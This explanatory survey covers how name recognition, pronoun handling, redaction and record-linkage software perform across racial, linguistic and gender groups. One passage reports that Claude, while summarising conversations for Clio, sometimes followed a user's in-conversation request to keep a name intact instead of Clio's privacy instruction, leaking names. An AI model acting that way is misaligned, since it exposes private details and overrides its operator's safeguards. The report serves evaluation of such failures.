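Experiments that change the training data provide stronger evidence of its effect. Xiao and colleagues retrained a spaCy model on hospital notes containing names from many groups, and its recall rose from 62% to 95%. When they used the same notes with only popular names, recall rose to 74%, and the gap between the model's results for popular and rare names widened.

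Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, trained a version of BERT to find identifying details, including names, addresses and telephone numbers, in medical notes. When trained on notes with American details, it found 99% of such details in new notes, but only between 75% and 83% of those in the style of Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French or Bengali speakers. When trained on all the styles, it found more than 99%. It still found at least 98% of the details in each of the five styles when the training notes covered the others but not that one. Developers may therefore not need examples from every naming tradition, provided that they have several.

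Rarity is a second possible cause, which Mansfield and colleagues tested by comparing names that were about equally common in the United States. In this comparison, which included only 20 Black-associated names, Google's tool missed 18% of those names and slightly more of the white-associated ones, so rarity may explain much of the large difference on the New York list. Rarity does not explain the results for Asian and Pacific Islander names, because Google's tool missed 51% of them and 19% of equally common white-associated names. Xiao and colleagues likewise found that their tools recognised rare white names better, on average, than more common Asian ones.

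Many names are also ordinary words or places, which makes them harder to recognise. The tools Xiao and colleagues tested performed worst on the full names An Dizon and An Son, and Cleveland Spikes was fifth worst. To test whether these double meanings explain the racial gap, the researchers used first names with double meanings for each group: Faith and Forest for white people, Prince and Ivory for Black people, and King and Young for Asian people. The groups still ranked in roughly the same order on most tools, so double meanings alone do not explain the gap. Amazon and Google do not publish their tools' training data, and Mansfield and colleagues declined to speculate about the cause.

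In English, a capital letter often shows that "Faith" or "Forest" is a name, and software relies heavily on this. When Mishra and colleagues put their sentences into lower case, CoreNLP recognised fewer than 6% of the names from any group. The racial gap also disappeared, because the system now missed nearly every name.

### Names in other languages

Arabic script has no capital letters, so an Arabic name that is also a word looks exactly like the word. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) tested language models on the same passages in Arabic and English, with names, foods, places and other items from Arab and Western culture. They asked Llama 3.3 to pick out the item in each passage. In English, it found more than 99% of both Arab and Western personal names. In Arabic, it found 63% of Arab women's names and 77% of Western women's, compared with 75%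 of Arab men's names and 76% of Western men's.

Naous and Xu found that models had trouble with very rare items, which fits the usual explanation for such a gap, that models were trained on too little text about the less favoured culture. But models also had trouble with Arab items whose written form was extremely common, many of which were also everyday words. The Arabic name of one location, for example, also means "proposed". Among frequently mentioned Arab places, the largest models found close to 90% of those with a single meaning and at most about 70% of those with several. Western places rarely had this problem, because a foreign name spelled in Arabic letters usually has no other meaning. Models also did worse on Arab place names that coincide with common words in Persian, Urdu or other languages that share the script. Personal names were less affected by this overlap, possibly because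 speakers of those languages use many of the same names.

Software does not always favour Western names. In *Camellia*, Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable test on four language models in nine Asian languages. They inserted either a local or a Western item into long social-media passages, again including foods and places as well as people. Most of the models were better at extracting the local items. Qwen 2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, found Japanese items 19 percentage points more often than Western ones in Japanese text. In Vietnamese, however, both Qwen and Llama did about 14 points better on Western items. Differences in Chinese were small, and so were most differences when the same passages were in English. Which group loses out therefore depends on the language and the model, and a developer who tests only in English could miss the problem.

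### Does it matter how a name is split into tokens?

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, keep some names whole and break others into pieces, as they do with many neopronouns. *Emily* may be one token while *Emilee* is two. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) examined how 12 tokenizers handle nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register. Only 4,052 names were a single token in all 12.

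They then looked at 7,469 fairly common names with a clear link to one group. Of the names associated with white people, 47% were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 46% for Asian and Pacific Islander names and 18% for Black names. The share was highest for white men's names, at 65%, and lowest for Black women's names, at 12%.

Some of this reflects how common and how long the names are. After allowing for both, Nayeem and Rafiei still found that the odds of a name being a single token were 58% lower for Black-associated names than for white-associated ones, 53% lower for Hispanic-associated names, and 55% higher for Asian and Pacific Islander names. (The odds are the chance that a name is a single token divided by the chance that it isn't.)

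Nayeem and Rafiei went on to study how a name affects a model's internal associations with qualities such as competence and trustworthiness. They did not test whether the model could recognise *Emilee* as a person, so these figures do not measure recognition.

Representing a name as a single token may not help a model recognise it. Naous and Xu found that models did worst on Arab place names that were a single token, especially when the token was also an everyday word. They think this is because the model then receives the same input for the place and the word, and has to tell them apart by context alone. Splitting a name into several tokens can make it more distinctive, but the pieces of a rare name may carry little information about it. A tokenizer that represents fewer Black women's names as single tokens treats those names differently, but it is an open question whether software misses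 them more often as a result.

### How well do recent language models do?

The early English tests used small, specialised programs. Large language models draw on far more knowledge of the world and use context better, so they might be expected to cope with unusual names. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, using a hard test called AmBench.

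The researchers collected about 12,000 real names that differ by exactly one letter from the name of a place, an organisation, a medical syndrome, a mineral or a bacterium. *Albanir*, a rare Brazilian first name, is close to Albania, and the surname *Adomite* is close to the mineral adamite. They removed any name that is also the name of one of these things. Then they placed each remaining name in five short passages that would make sense whether the name referred to a person or to something else, such as "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site." For comparison, they put 200 of the most popular American first names into the same kinds of passage.

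Nearly all of the 12 language models found at least 96% of the popular names. Recall on the ambiguous names was typically 20–40% lower. GPT-5 found 97% of the popular names and 72% of the ambiguous ones, but only 12% of the ambiguous names that resembled minerals. Flair, an older type of specialised name finder, found 83% of the ambiguous names, more than most of the language models did.

The models seem to miss some names because they don't treat odd-looking words as possible names. When Pham and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash to consider that an odd-looking word might be a name, and gave it an example much like the test passages, its recall rose from 78% to 95%. A developer would not normally know in advance which example to give.

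Newer models have generally done better. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro found 59% of the ambiguous names, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 81%. In an addendum, Pham and colleagues report that Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash found 92–93%, with no false detections. They conclude that the best models may have closed the gap and that the test now needs to be harder. The earlier models' low scores are therefore a poor guide to how well the best current models perform, though older and smaller models remain in use where speed or cost matters.

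AmBench is also deliberately difficult. When Pham and colleagues asked 204 people to classify some of the names that models often got wrong, the participants recognised only about two thirds as names of people. Newspapers normally give a full name and perhaps a job or an age, which are the clues that the rules behind JRC-Names use. The models also often recognised a name in one passage and missed it in another. This is less damaging to a database than a consistent failure, because a person missed in one article may be picked up in the next.

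AmBench measures a disadvantage for people whose names are spelled in certain ways. Pham and colleagues point out that these people are not a demographic category in the usual sense, but expect the disadvantage to fall more heavily on those whose names lie outside the dominant languages. The improvement from Gemini 1.5 to 3.0 does not show how large the remaining differences in recognition are between, for example, Black and white Americans' names.

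### Names that non-binary people choose

None of these studies tests names that non-binary people have chosen for themselves. The studies by Mishra, Mansfield, Zambare and Xiao and their respective colleagues all used lists of male and female names. Xiao and colleagues mention transgender and non-binary people's names as a subject for future work.

The closest evidence concerns the features that Dev and colleagues noticed in many such names. Xiao and colleagues' results for the names Cleveland and An suggest that overlap with ordinary words is an obstacle, and AmBench suggests that unusual spellings are too when they resemble something else. For single letters, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), which documents a tool that removes personal details from text, lists initials among the things the tool may miss.

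Xiao and colleagues also compared names that fitted the gender suggested by nearby words, such as "Mrs." or "son", with names that did not. Eight of the nine tools did better when the two agreed, although the estimates were imprecise. The tools apparently use gender as a clue, even though inferring it is not part of their task. They could therefore be more likely to miss the name of someone whose first name is usually a woman's but whose medical notes say "he", whether or not the name is unusual.

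We can predict from this that software will miss River Lindqvist more often than Anna Berg, at least where a text gives only the first name. Including the surname may help, since "Lindqvist" is not an English word, and most of the tools did much better when Xiao and colleagues gave them credit for finding just the surname of someone with an ambiguous first name. But we can't estimate the effect for non-binary people as a group from this evidence, because many have ordinary names and we don't know what share have names that are hard to recognise.

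### When a missed name stays visible

Hospitals, courts and companies also use name recognition to remove names from documents before sharing them, a process called redaction or de-identification. If the system misses a name, anyone who reads the document can see it. The same failure that keeps River out of a database of scientists could leave River as the only identifiable patient in a set of hospital notes.

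Most of the tools that Mansfield, Xiao and their colleagues tested are sold or distributed to redact names, so the racial differences they found are differences in privacy. Repeating a name makes exposure more likely, because redaction has to catch every mention, whereas a database needs to catch only one. If software finds 95% of mentions and a patient's name occurs three times, the chance that at least one remains is about 14%, assuming independent errors. At 90%, it is 27%. A five-point gap in recall between two groups therefore becomes a 13-point gap in the share of people exposed.

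The kind of mistake also matters. If software mistakes a woman's name, Charlotte, for the city, she will be missing from a database of people. A redaction tool that also removes place names will still hide her name. It will leave her name visible only if the software misses it or gives it a label the tool doesn't redact.

Developers can reduce the risk by having software remove anything doubtful, but removing too much can make medical notes less useful for research. In Zambare and colleagues' tests, a large version of Llama found at least 95% of the identifying details in every style, but a quarter of what it removed from ordinary American notes was not identifying.

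Pham and colleagues tested their ambiguous names on Clio, a system Anthropic uses to study how people use its chatbot Claude. Clio has Claude summarise conversations without names or other private details. In simulated conversations where a user wanted a text paraphrased, the ambiguous names appeared in 4% of the summaries. This rose to 18% when the user also asked for the name to stay intact even if it looked like a typo, because Claude sometimes followed that request instead of Clio's instruction. Popular names appeared in just under 8% of summaries with or without that request, and most of these were names such as Austin and Virginia that are also places. A leaked name may still not reach a human reader, because Clio then groups the summaries, discards small groups and checks the result for private information.

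Redaction tools released in 2026 still have trouble with names. The documentation for one of them, OpenAI's Privacy Filter, warns that it may miss uncommon names, names that follow regional conventions and names that were scarce in its training data. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an evaluation on 32 sets of test data, gave the tool an average score of 0.40 out of 1 for personal names and 0.78 for email addresses. Both misses and false alarms lower the score, and the tool produced many false alarms, so 0.40 does not mean that it missed 60% of names.

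*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) examines "race-blind charging", in which software removes names and other signs of race from case files before prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 67% of the real criminal cases it was tested on, compared with 71% for Presidio (an older tool from Microsoft) and 23% for a tool running on the language model GPT-5.4.

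These are rates per case, and a case file can contain many names. If its errors were independent, a tool that found 95% of names would leave at least one visible in 64% of files with twenty names each. The rates also combine everyone's names, so they can't be used to tell whether the names left visible were disproportionately those of Black, Hispanic or Asian people. This matters because the prosecutor is not supposed to see names that suggest a person's race.

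## Which pronouns do systems fail to handle?

Much of the information about a person in an article is attached to a pronoun, such as "she" or "xe", and not to the person's name. Software can fail to recognize a word as a pronoun, link the pronoun to the wrong person, or choose the wrong pronoun when it writes text. The first two errors affect who enters a compiled record. A program that makes the third error by writing "he" for River Lindqvist misgenders xem but doesn't remove xem from the database. The best-known recent tests measure which pronouns software chooses when it writes, so they are only indirect evidence about who gets left out.

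### Noticing that a word is a pronoun

Cao and Daumé assembled 95 documents in which people often use pronouns other than he and she. The documents are Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, articles from LGBTQ periodicals, and fan fiction whose authors gave permission. Of the pronouns in these documents, 35% are "they" and 18% are neopronouns.

They ran five free coreference systems, dating from 2010 to 2017, on these documents. They measured the share of pronouns each system picked out as referring to someone, whether or not it chose the right person. Every system found at least 95% of the uses of "he" and "she". The share was about 90% for "they" and about 13% for neopronouns. Two systems from Stanford never found a neopronoun, so if 13% is the average for all five, the other three found about 22%.

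On the full task, which includes linking, the best system scored 34 out of 100, while one of the Stanford systems scores 60 on a standard test. Pronouns probably account for only part of this difference, because the documents are difficult in other ways. For example, some of the people in them change their name or pronouns partway through.

Few researchers had designed systems for such texts. Cao and Daumé reviewed published coreference research and found 14 papers on English that dealt with gender as a social category. Only one of them considered neopronouns or the use of "they" for a specific person.

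### Linking the pronoun to a person

Newer systems did better on "they", but not always on neopronouns. Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024), in *WINOPRON*, wrote 360 sentence templates about two people and filled each with forms of "he", "she", "they" and "xe". In one sentence, a counselor informs a patient that "xyr qualifications were in psychology", so "xyr" must mean the counselor. The paired sentence ends with xyr insurance covering the sessions, so "xyr" must mean the patient. The table's scores, out of 100, combine how many pronouns a system linked with how many of its links were correct.

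| System | he | she | they | xe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingMess | 79.2 | 76.3 | 67.5 | 8.5 |
| CAW-coref | 79.6 | 76.6 | 63.7 | 38.6 |
| SpanBERT, large | 71.5 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 68.5 |
| FLAN-T5, XL | 88.8 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 88.0 |

LingMess and CAW-coref are specialised coreference systems that were among the best available. SpanBERT is a language model with extra training in coreference, and FLAN-T5 is a general language model that answers written questions.

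All of the links LingMess made for neopronouns were correct, but it linked only 4.4% of them. Gautam and colleagues also wrote simpler sentences that mention only one person, so LingMess couldn't choose the wrong one. In these sentences, it linked 86.4% of the uses of "he" but only 1.1% of the uses of "xe". It seems not to treat "xe" as a pronoun at all, the same failure that Cao and Daumé found in much older systems.

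To test FLAN-T5 on xe, the researchers asked it questions such as who "xyr" referred to, and most versions of the question listed the possible answers. Because the questions told the model which word to interpret, its high score doesn't show that it would notice the pronoun on its own. Smaller versions of FLAN-T5 did little better than chance on all four pronouns.

The XL version of FLAN-T5 was about equally accurate on each of the four pronouns overall, but changing only the pronoun often changed its answer. It gave the right answer for all four pronouns on only 55% of the templates.

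These differences are large enough to determine whether someone is recorded. In the earlier example, River and Anna Berg each have ten mentions, six of them pronouns, and the software has to find five to record a person. At LingMess's rates for pronouns, it would be expected to find 8.1 of Anna's mentions and 3.9 of River's. At FLAN-T5 XL's rates, the figures are 9.0 and 8.9, provided that another program has already identified the pronouns.

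### When "they" means one person

Software usually recognizes singular "they" but may take it to mean a group. For example, the tool that Dev and colleagues showed their survey respondents linked "they" to a soccer team instead of to Alice Smith.

Dev and colleagues tested how well BERT can distinguish singular "they" from plural "they". They hid the pronoun in each passage and trained BERT to judge from the surrounding text whether the missing word was singular or plural. BERT correctly classified 83.3% of new passages with plural "they" when the singular examples in training were about people called "he", but 67.7% when those examples were about individuals called "they".

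Some of the difficulty comes from English rather than the software. Cao and Daumé took Wikipedia passages that name two people, replaced "he" and "she" with neutral pronouns, and asked crowdworkers who each pronoun referred to. Their accuracy fell significantly, because "they" doesn't rule out one of the two people as "she" often does. This ambiguity doesn't explain failures on neopronouns such as "xe". If only one person in an article uses "xe", the pronoun should identify that person better than "she" would.

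The best recent language models seem to have largely overcome the problem with singular "they". In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people and more than 40 configurations of language models to classify uses of "they" in 174 Reddit comments as referring to a group, nobody in particular (as in "any expert worth their salt") or one specific person. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the majority vote of the human participants and 95.7% for the best individual. When Hartmann tried the same kind of task on GPT-3 in 2022, the results were disappointing.

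The task was easier than compiling a record, though, because Hartmann pointed out the word to classify, explained the categories in 250 words and left out comments that were truly ambiguous. The "one specific person" category also combines non-binary people with people whose gender the commenter didn't know or mention, so the score doesn't measure accuracy on non-binary people.

There is a little evidence that good models no longer misread neopronouns. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, rewrote 100 mathematical word problems with 11 sets of pronouns, eight of them neopronouns. Most models were about as accurate with one set as with another. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 85% and DeepSeek V3 92%. But each problem names only one person, so a model may be able to work out the answer without identifying who "xe" is.

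None of these studies measures how many facts a current model records from an ordinary news article about someone who uses xe, which is what a database builder would need to know. Older specialised systems also still matter, because they remain competitive and run quickly. Hartmann reports that they clearly beat systems based on large language models in a 2025 coreference competition. One team found that a traditional system processed its data in 16 minutes, while its language model took about a day and a half. An organisation that processes 100,000 articles a day, as the Joint Research Centre did for JRC-Names, has good reason to prefer the faster kind.

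### Why neopronouns are hard

The most obvious cause of failure is that some pronouns are rare in written text. Dev and colleagues counted pronouns in the English Wikipedia of March 2021 and found more than 15 million uses of "he", 4.8 million of "she" and 4.9 million of "they", but only about 4,500 of "xe" and 7,400 of "ze".

Even these small numbers are too high, since most of the matches were not pronouns. "Xe" was usually the name of an organisation, and "ze" was usually a Polish word. One "Zir" was part of a place name in an account of a First World War battle. "They" is common, but a large share of its uses are plural.

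Language software learns what a word means largely from the words around it, so it can learn the wrong meaning for a pronoun. Dev and colleagues trained a set of word vectors on Wikipedia and found that the words with vectors most similar to "he" included "his", "man" and "himself", while those for "xe" were fragments such as "xa", "gtx" and "xf". Software that has learned to associate "xe" with abbreviations is unlikely to recognize that it refers to a person.

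Better text is hard to collect. The Non-Binary Wiki uses neopronouns as pronouns, but Dev and colleagues found that it consists mostly of short biographies, has less varied sentences than the rest of Wikipedia, and focuses mainly on Western cultures.

They also tested whether BERT could keep using a pronoun it had just read. They wrote pairs of sentences in which the first used a pronoun (for example, Alex goes to the hospital for "xir" appointment), and hid the pronoun at the start of the second. Across 919 names that are not strongly male or female, BERT correctly supplied "he" 86% of the time, "she" 79% and "they" 52%. It never supplied "xe" or "ze". But BERT fills a gap with a token from its vocabulary, which contains neither word, so the zeros partly reflect that limit and not just a failure to follow the pronoun from one sentence to the next.

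Tokenization is a more specific explanation for why language models mishandle neopronouns. *Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) examines byte-pair encoding, which many popular language models use to build their vocabulary. The method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces until the vocabulary reaches a set size, which leaves rare words in pieces. In the tokenizer the paper examines, "him" and "her" are single tokens, while "xem" becomes "x" and "em", and "zir" becomes "z" and "ir". Across all their forms, "he" and "she" average 1.20 tokens, and neopronouns average 1.87. Since a piece such as "em" also occurs in many unrelated words, it carries little information about the pronoun.

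Ovalle and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models. They stated a person's pronouns and had each model choose one to fill a gap in the next sentence. The models chose correctly between 73% and 97% of the time for he, between 56% and 76% for she, and less than 1% of the time for xe.

In another test, the models could make the grammatical mistake of putting a word such as "the" or "those" before a pronoun. They did so 85% to 95% of the time with "xe" and 3% to 24% of the time with "he" and "she". This suggests that the models treated "xe" as an ordinary noun, which would affect how they read text as well as how they write it. The more grammatical mistakes a model made with a pronoun, the more often it misgendered people who use it.

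Researchers tested a remedy by giving every form of the neopronoun its own token and training the models further on text that contained it. The best result was 58.4% correct, compared with 14.1% for similar training with the usual split tokens. Retraining only the layer that stores the tokens' vectors was often enough, and it outperformed retraining the whole model in three quarters of cases.

Splitting neopronouns into several tokens evidently causes some of the errors, but it can't explain all of them. The Pythia tokenizer already kept "xe" itself as a single token, and the models still almost never chose the right neopronoun. Even with the remedy, they did worse on neopronouns than they had on "he" without it. Developers can also retrain coreference systems on text with substituted pronouns.

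### Writing the right pronoun

MISGENDERED, a test published by Hossain, Dev and Singh in 2023, gives a model a person's pronouns and then a sentence with a missing pronoun to fill in. In a typical item, Aamari uses xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself, and the sentence is about lending Aamari a book. Models of the time filled in 75.9% of the gaps correctly for he and she, 31.0% for they and 7.6% for neopronouns such as xe. Including a few worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy on neopronouns to between 45% and 65%.

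*Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test in July 2025 on five newer models, in an expanded version called MISGENDERED+. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns are averages over eight neopronouns.

| Model | he | they | Neopronouns | Neopronouns, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 98.2 | 96.8 | 97.9 |
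| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 99.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3 | 94.2 | 73.9 | 94.3 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 | 64.4 | 61.8 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 | 24.0 | 30.7 | 89.1 |

The disadvantage of neopronouns had almost disappeared for the two strongest models. Claude 4 Sonnet was right every time for "xe" and did worst on "he", where worked examples lowered its score to 86.4%.

DeepSeek may have scored low at first because its prompt did not make clear what sort of answer the test required. With worked examples, its score for "he" rose from 21.0% to 77.9%. Tang and colleagues suggest that it may have been trained on less English, but that explanation seems less likely, since a model that writes fluent English can surely use "he" correctly.

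The evidence of weakness is more convincing for Qwen-Turbo, because it handled "he" and "she" well from the start and improved only modestly with examples. It also struggled with forms such as "hers" or "xyrs". Across all pronouns, it filled in 34% of the gaps that called for these forms, compared with 91% of those that called for a subject such as "xe".

Tang and colleagues also reversed the task, asking models whether the person in sentences such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" was most likely male, female or non-binary. GPT-4o chose "non-binary" for 99.9% of the sentences with neopronouns. When those sentences used a man's name, DeepSeek-V3 chose "non-binary" for only 70% and Qwen-Turbo for 66%, so the name sometimes outweighed the pronoun. Claude 4 Sonnet did well on neopronouns, but chose "male" for only 42% of sentences that combined a woman's name with "he".

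This reading task resembles what software would do to fill in a gender field, but its answer key is questionable because pronouns don't determine gender. A woman may use "he", and a non-binary person may use "she". A model that made no guess would be more accurate about people than one that scored 100% on the task.

Models do less well when they write more freely. Shan and colleagues gave 22 models the start of a text that included a person's pronouns and let them continue it. They measured how often the pronouns in the continuation came from the same set, averaged over all 11 sets. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.75, GPT-4o 0.73 and GPT-4 0.65, compared with 0.22 for the much older GPT-2.

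These scores partly reflect writing style. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored poorly because almost half of its continuations contained no pronoun, which is not a form of misgendering. The scores are also out of date, since Shan and colleagues tested most of the commercial models in the summer of 2024 and Claude 4 in May 2025.

When the prompt gave no pronoun, as in "My friend is a doctor", none of the models produced a neopronoun. Shan and colleagues count this against them, because their index gives the highest score to a model that uses he, she and each of the eight neopronouns equally often. (The index excludes "they".) This is a strange ideal, since hardly any doctors use "thon", one of the eight. But the complete absence of neopronouns does mean that text these models write without being given a pronoun won't help later models learn them.

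### Keeping two people's pronouns apart

Most of these writing tests involve one person, while real articles usually mention several. Researchers call the ability to keep using each person's pronouns "pronoun fidelity". In a typical test, one sentence refers to a technician as "they", the next refers to a customer as "she", and the model has to fill in the technician's pronoun in a third. People make almost no mistakes on this task. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier research, a single sentence about someone else reduced models' accuracy by 34%.

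Trinley and colleagues looked inside ten open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, for the source of these errors. They considered three mechanisms for choosing a pronoun. A model may store the technician and "they" together and retrieve the pair, which gives the right answer. It may repeat the most recent pronoun, "she". Or it may follow a stereotype and choose "he" because it associates technicians with men.

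To test whether a mechanism was at work, they ran a model on two versions of a text and moved part of its internal state from one run to the other. If moving the part that seemed to carry the stereotype made the model switch to the stereotypical pronoun, that part helped cause the answer. They found evidence of all three mechanisms in the models they tested this way.

They then tried to predict each model's choices by giving every pronoun a score:

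score = *b* (if it is the person's stated pronoun) + *r* (if it is the most recent pronoun) + *s* (if it fits the stereotype)

The values of *r* and *s* can differ between pronouns, so a model can be more likely to repeat "he" than "they". The similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities was between 0.915 and 0.995, where 1 means identical.

The stereotype term alone already reached between 0.87 and 0.99, so that result supports a three-way competition less strongly than it seems to. Removing the term for the stated pronoun usually made little difference, and for two of the ten models it improved the prediction. Removing the other two terms usually worsened the prediction most. The models therefore seem to have relied mainly on repetition and stereotypes, even though they were also capable of answering correctly.

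In one version of Qwen, switching off a single component that copied the most recent pronoun raised accuracy from 46% to 90% on 50 examples. So at least some of these errors come from one tendency overriding another, not from missing information.

Trinley and colleagues left out neopronouns because they are rare in training text and tokenizers usually split them. It is therefore still unknown whether a model that writes "she" for River is repeating Anna's pronoun or has failed to learn "xe". They also didn't test reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and make different mistakes.

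Such errors could still affect who is recorded if one program summarises articles and another compiles a database from the summaries. If an article mentions both scientists and its summary calls River "she", the second program may credit River's work to Anna, even if it correctly handles every pronoun it reads.

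## Where has faulty name matching removed people from real records?

Governments and hospitals compile many of their records from forms, and they need to know whether a name on one form belongs to the same person as a name in another file. Matching errors can remove people from the record. If software misses a match, an election office may put a voter's application on hold, or a health study may leave a patient out. If it wrongly matches a voter to someone on a list of deaths, the election office can strike a living Maria Garcia from the voter roll because another Maria Garcia has died.

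### How a program scores two entries

The simplest matching method links two entries only if certain fields are identical. Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues try this in *Probabilistic record linkage* (2015) on two small files that list the same four people. Exact matching on first and last names links only one of the four, because the files differ in capital letters, hyphens, nicknames and spelling.

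The main alternative, which Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out in 1969, adds up evidence from several fields. Each field has two probabilities. The chance that it agrees when both entries belong to the same person is *m*, which is below 1 because people make typing errors and change their names. The chance that it agrees for two different people is *u*. The program then adds

log₂(*m* / *u*) if the field agrees, or log₂((1 − *m*) / (1 − *u*)) if it disagrees.

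Each extra point doubles the odds that the entries belong to the same person. If *m* is 0.95 and *u* is 0.001 for surnames, agreement adds 9.9 points and disagreement subtracts 4.3.

The total needed to accept a match depends on how likely a match was to begin with. Suppose two files list the same 10,000 people, so a random pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching. The table uses the surname figures above and invented figures for first names (*m* = 0.95, *u* = 0.01) and dates of birth (*m* = 0.98, *u* = 0.00005).

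| Fields that agree | Points | Chance that it is the same person |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth, first name, surname | 30.7 | over 99.99% |
| Date of birth, first name | 16.5 | 90% |
| Date of birth only | 5.6 | 0.5% |

The people running the program usually set two thresholds. The program links pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and sends the rest to a clerk. If the upper threshold is 95%, the clerk decides whether to link the records of someone who changed only their surname. If River Lindqvist changed both names between the two files, the program would almost certainly treat xem as two people.

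The formula is accurate only if errors in different fields are independent, and Sayers and colleagues warn that they often aren't. A clerk unfamiliar with the language of a person's names will probably misspell both, so the case in the last row of the table may be more common for some groups than calculated.

### Why the same formula works less well for some names

Suppose clerks record 20% of one group's surnames inconsistently, compared with 5% of everyone else's. The group's true *m* is 0.80, so the correct penalty for a disagreement is 2.3 points. A program that uses an *m* of 0.95 for everyone subtracts 4.3 points instead. Members of the group therefore get the penalty four times as often as other people, and each time it is 2 points too large.

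Hyphens and accents are the easiest cause to fix, since a program can remove them before it compares names. For example, *Construction of the Armenian Surname List* describes software that scored "Ter-Minasyan" and "Ter Minasyan" as a perfect match.

Programs can also count similar spellings as partial matches. A common method counts the single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other, divides by the length of the longer name, and subtracts the result from 1. "Steele" and "Steel" are then 83% alike, and "Ben-Shlomo" and "BenShlomo" are 90% alike. Sayers and colleagues point out that this is inequitable, because one error lowers a short name's score more. One wrong letter reduces the score to 67% for "Kim" and 50% for "Li".

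Other programs compare names by sound, using codes such as Soundex and NYSIIS. Sayers and colleagues note that these codes were designed for anglicised names. Researchers have since developed separate codes for Spanish names, according to *An Introduction to Probabilistic Record Linkage with a Focus on Linkage Processing*.

Differences of script are harder to remove. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested five automatic schemes for converting names from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, into Latin letters. The schemes reproduced the recorded Latin spelling for only 0.8% to 4.5% of the names, and on average about a third of the characters were different. A program that only converts the names in one file and compares them with those in another will therefore find a great many mismatches. This matters less when the files contain other details. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot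 Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) notes that people's names are usually similar enough across sources to match, and that dates of birth and sex also help.

Widely shared surnames cause the opposite error. If 2% of people share a surname, agreement on it should add 5.6 points. A program that assumes a *u* of 0.001 adds 9.9, which overstates the odds of a match twentyfold. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a collection of 755,540 human judgements about entries in sanctions lists, includes a pair that a name-based program scored at 0.98, close to the maximum. The paper uses this pair to show how such programs fail on common names when there is no unique identifier, such as a passport number.

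A program can reduce false matches by giving common surnames fewer points, but this makes missed matches more likely because people with those surnames then need more evidence from other fields. If two entries for one person agree on surname and date of birth but have different first names, the program would use the figures above to calculate a 99% chance of a match for a rare surname and 82% for the common one.

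### Do matching programs treat groups differently?

In *Through the Fairness Lens* (2023), Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues tested 13 matching programs, some of them on the names of computer scientists at universities in China and Germany. They took real names from a public ranking of departments, copied them, and randomly added, removed or replaced a character in the copies. The programs then had to pair each scientist with the altered entry. The table shows five of the programs.

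| Program | True matches found: China | True matches found: Germany | Declared matches that were right: China | Declared matches that were right: Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN (neural) | 40% | 70% | 86% | 94% |
| Ditto (neural) | 59% | 85% | 77% | 94% |
| GNEM (neural) | 78% | 90% | 83% | 92% |
| Support vector machine | 95% | 87% | 94% | 99% |
| Random forest | 96% | 89% | 98% | 99% |

All five neural programs, which learn their own representations of text, missed more of the Chinese matches. None of the six conventional programs did. (These calculate standard measures of similarity for each field and learn how to combine them.)

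Shahbazi and colleagues say the neural programs missed matches because Chinese names look similar in Latin letters, which makes the models too sensitive to small differences. For instance, one program failed to match "LinLin Shen" with "Linlin phen". But the conventional programs handled the same names, so this similarity can't be the whole explanation.

The last two columns are less reliable evidence of a group difference. To make the Chinese group larger, the researchers discarded 80% of the non-matching pairs that included someone in Germany, which left fewer chances for false matches among the Germans. If the discarded pairs were typical, restoring them would reduce Ditto's 94% for Germany to about 76%, roughly the same as its figure for China.

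The errors were also artificial, and equally common for both groups. This is a good way to isolate the effect of similar names, but it leaves out transliteration, reversed name order and other errors that affect one group more than another, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

In another test, Shahbazi and colleagues used US criminal records to construct an imaginary no-fly list that was 52% Black and a passenger list that was 20% Black. All five neural programs had a higher share of false matches among those they declared for Black passengers. The smallest gap was 20% against 18%, and the largest was 19% against 5%. Ditto matched a James Brown with a "Samanthai Browne". The conventional programs again did better, and those that could run on the data made no mistakes.

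In *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026) trained a language model to identify the parts of Indian personal names before training it to decide whether two names belong to the same person. Their company uses it to verify identities on a fantasy sports platform with more than 250 million users. The approach seems promising for handling inconsistent transliteration, though a high average score would not rule out worse results for some communities.

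### Pairs that are never compared

Two files of 10,000 people each contain 100 million possible pairs, and national files contain far more. Programs therefore use a step called blocking to choose which pairs to compare. They might compare only people in the same region, which reduces 100 million pairs to 10 million if there are ten equal regions. If a person's two entries end up in different regions, no later step can link them.

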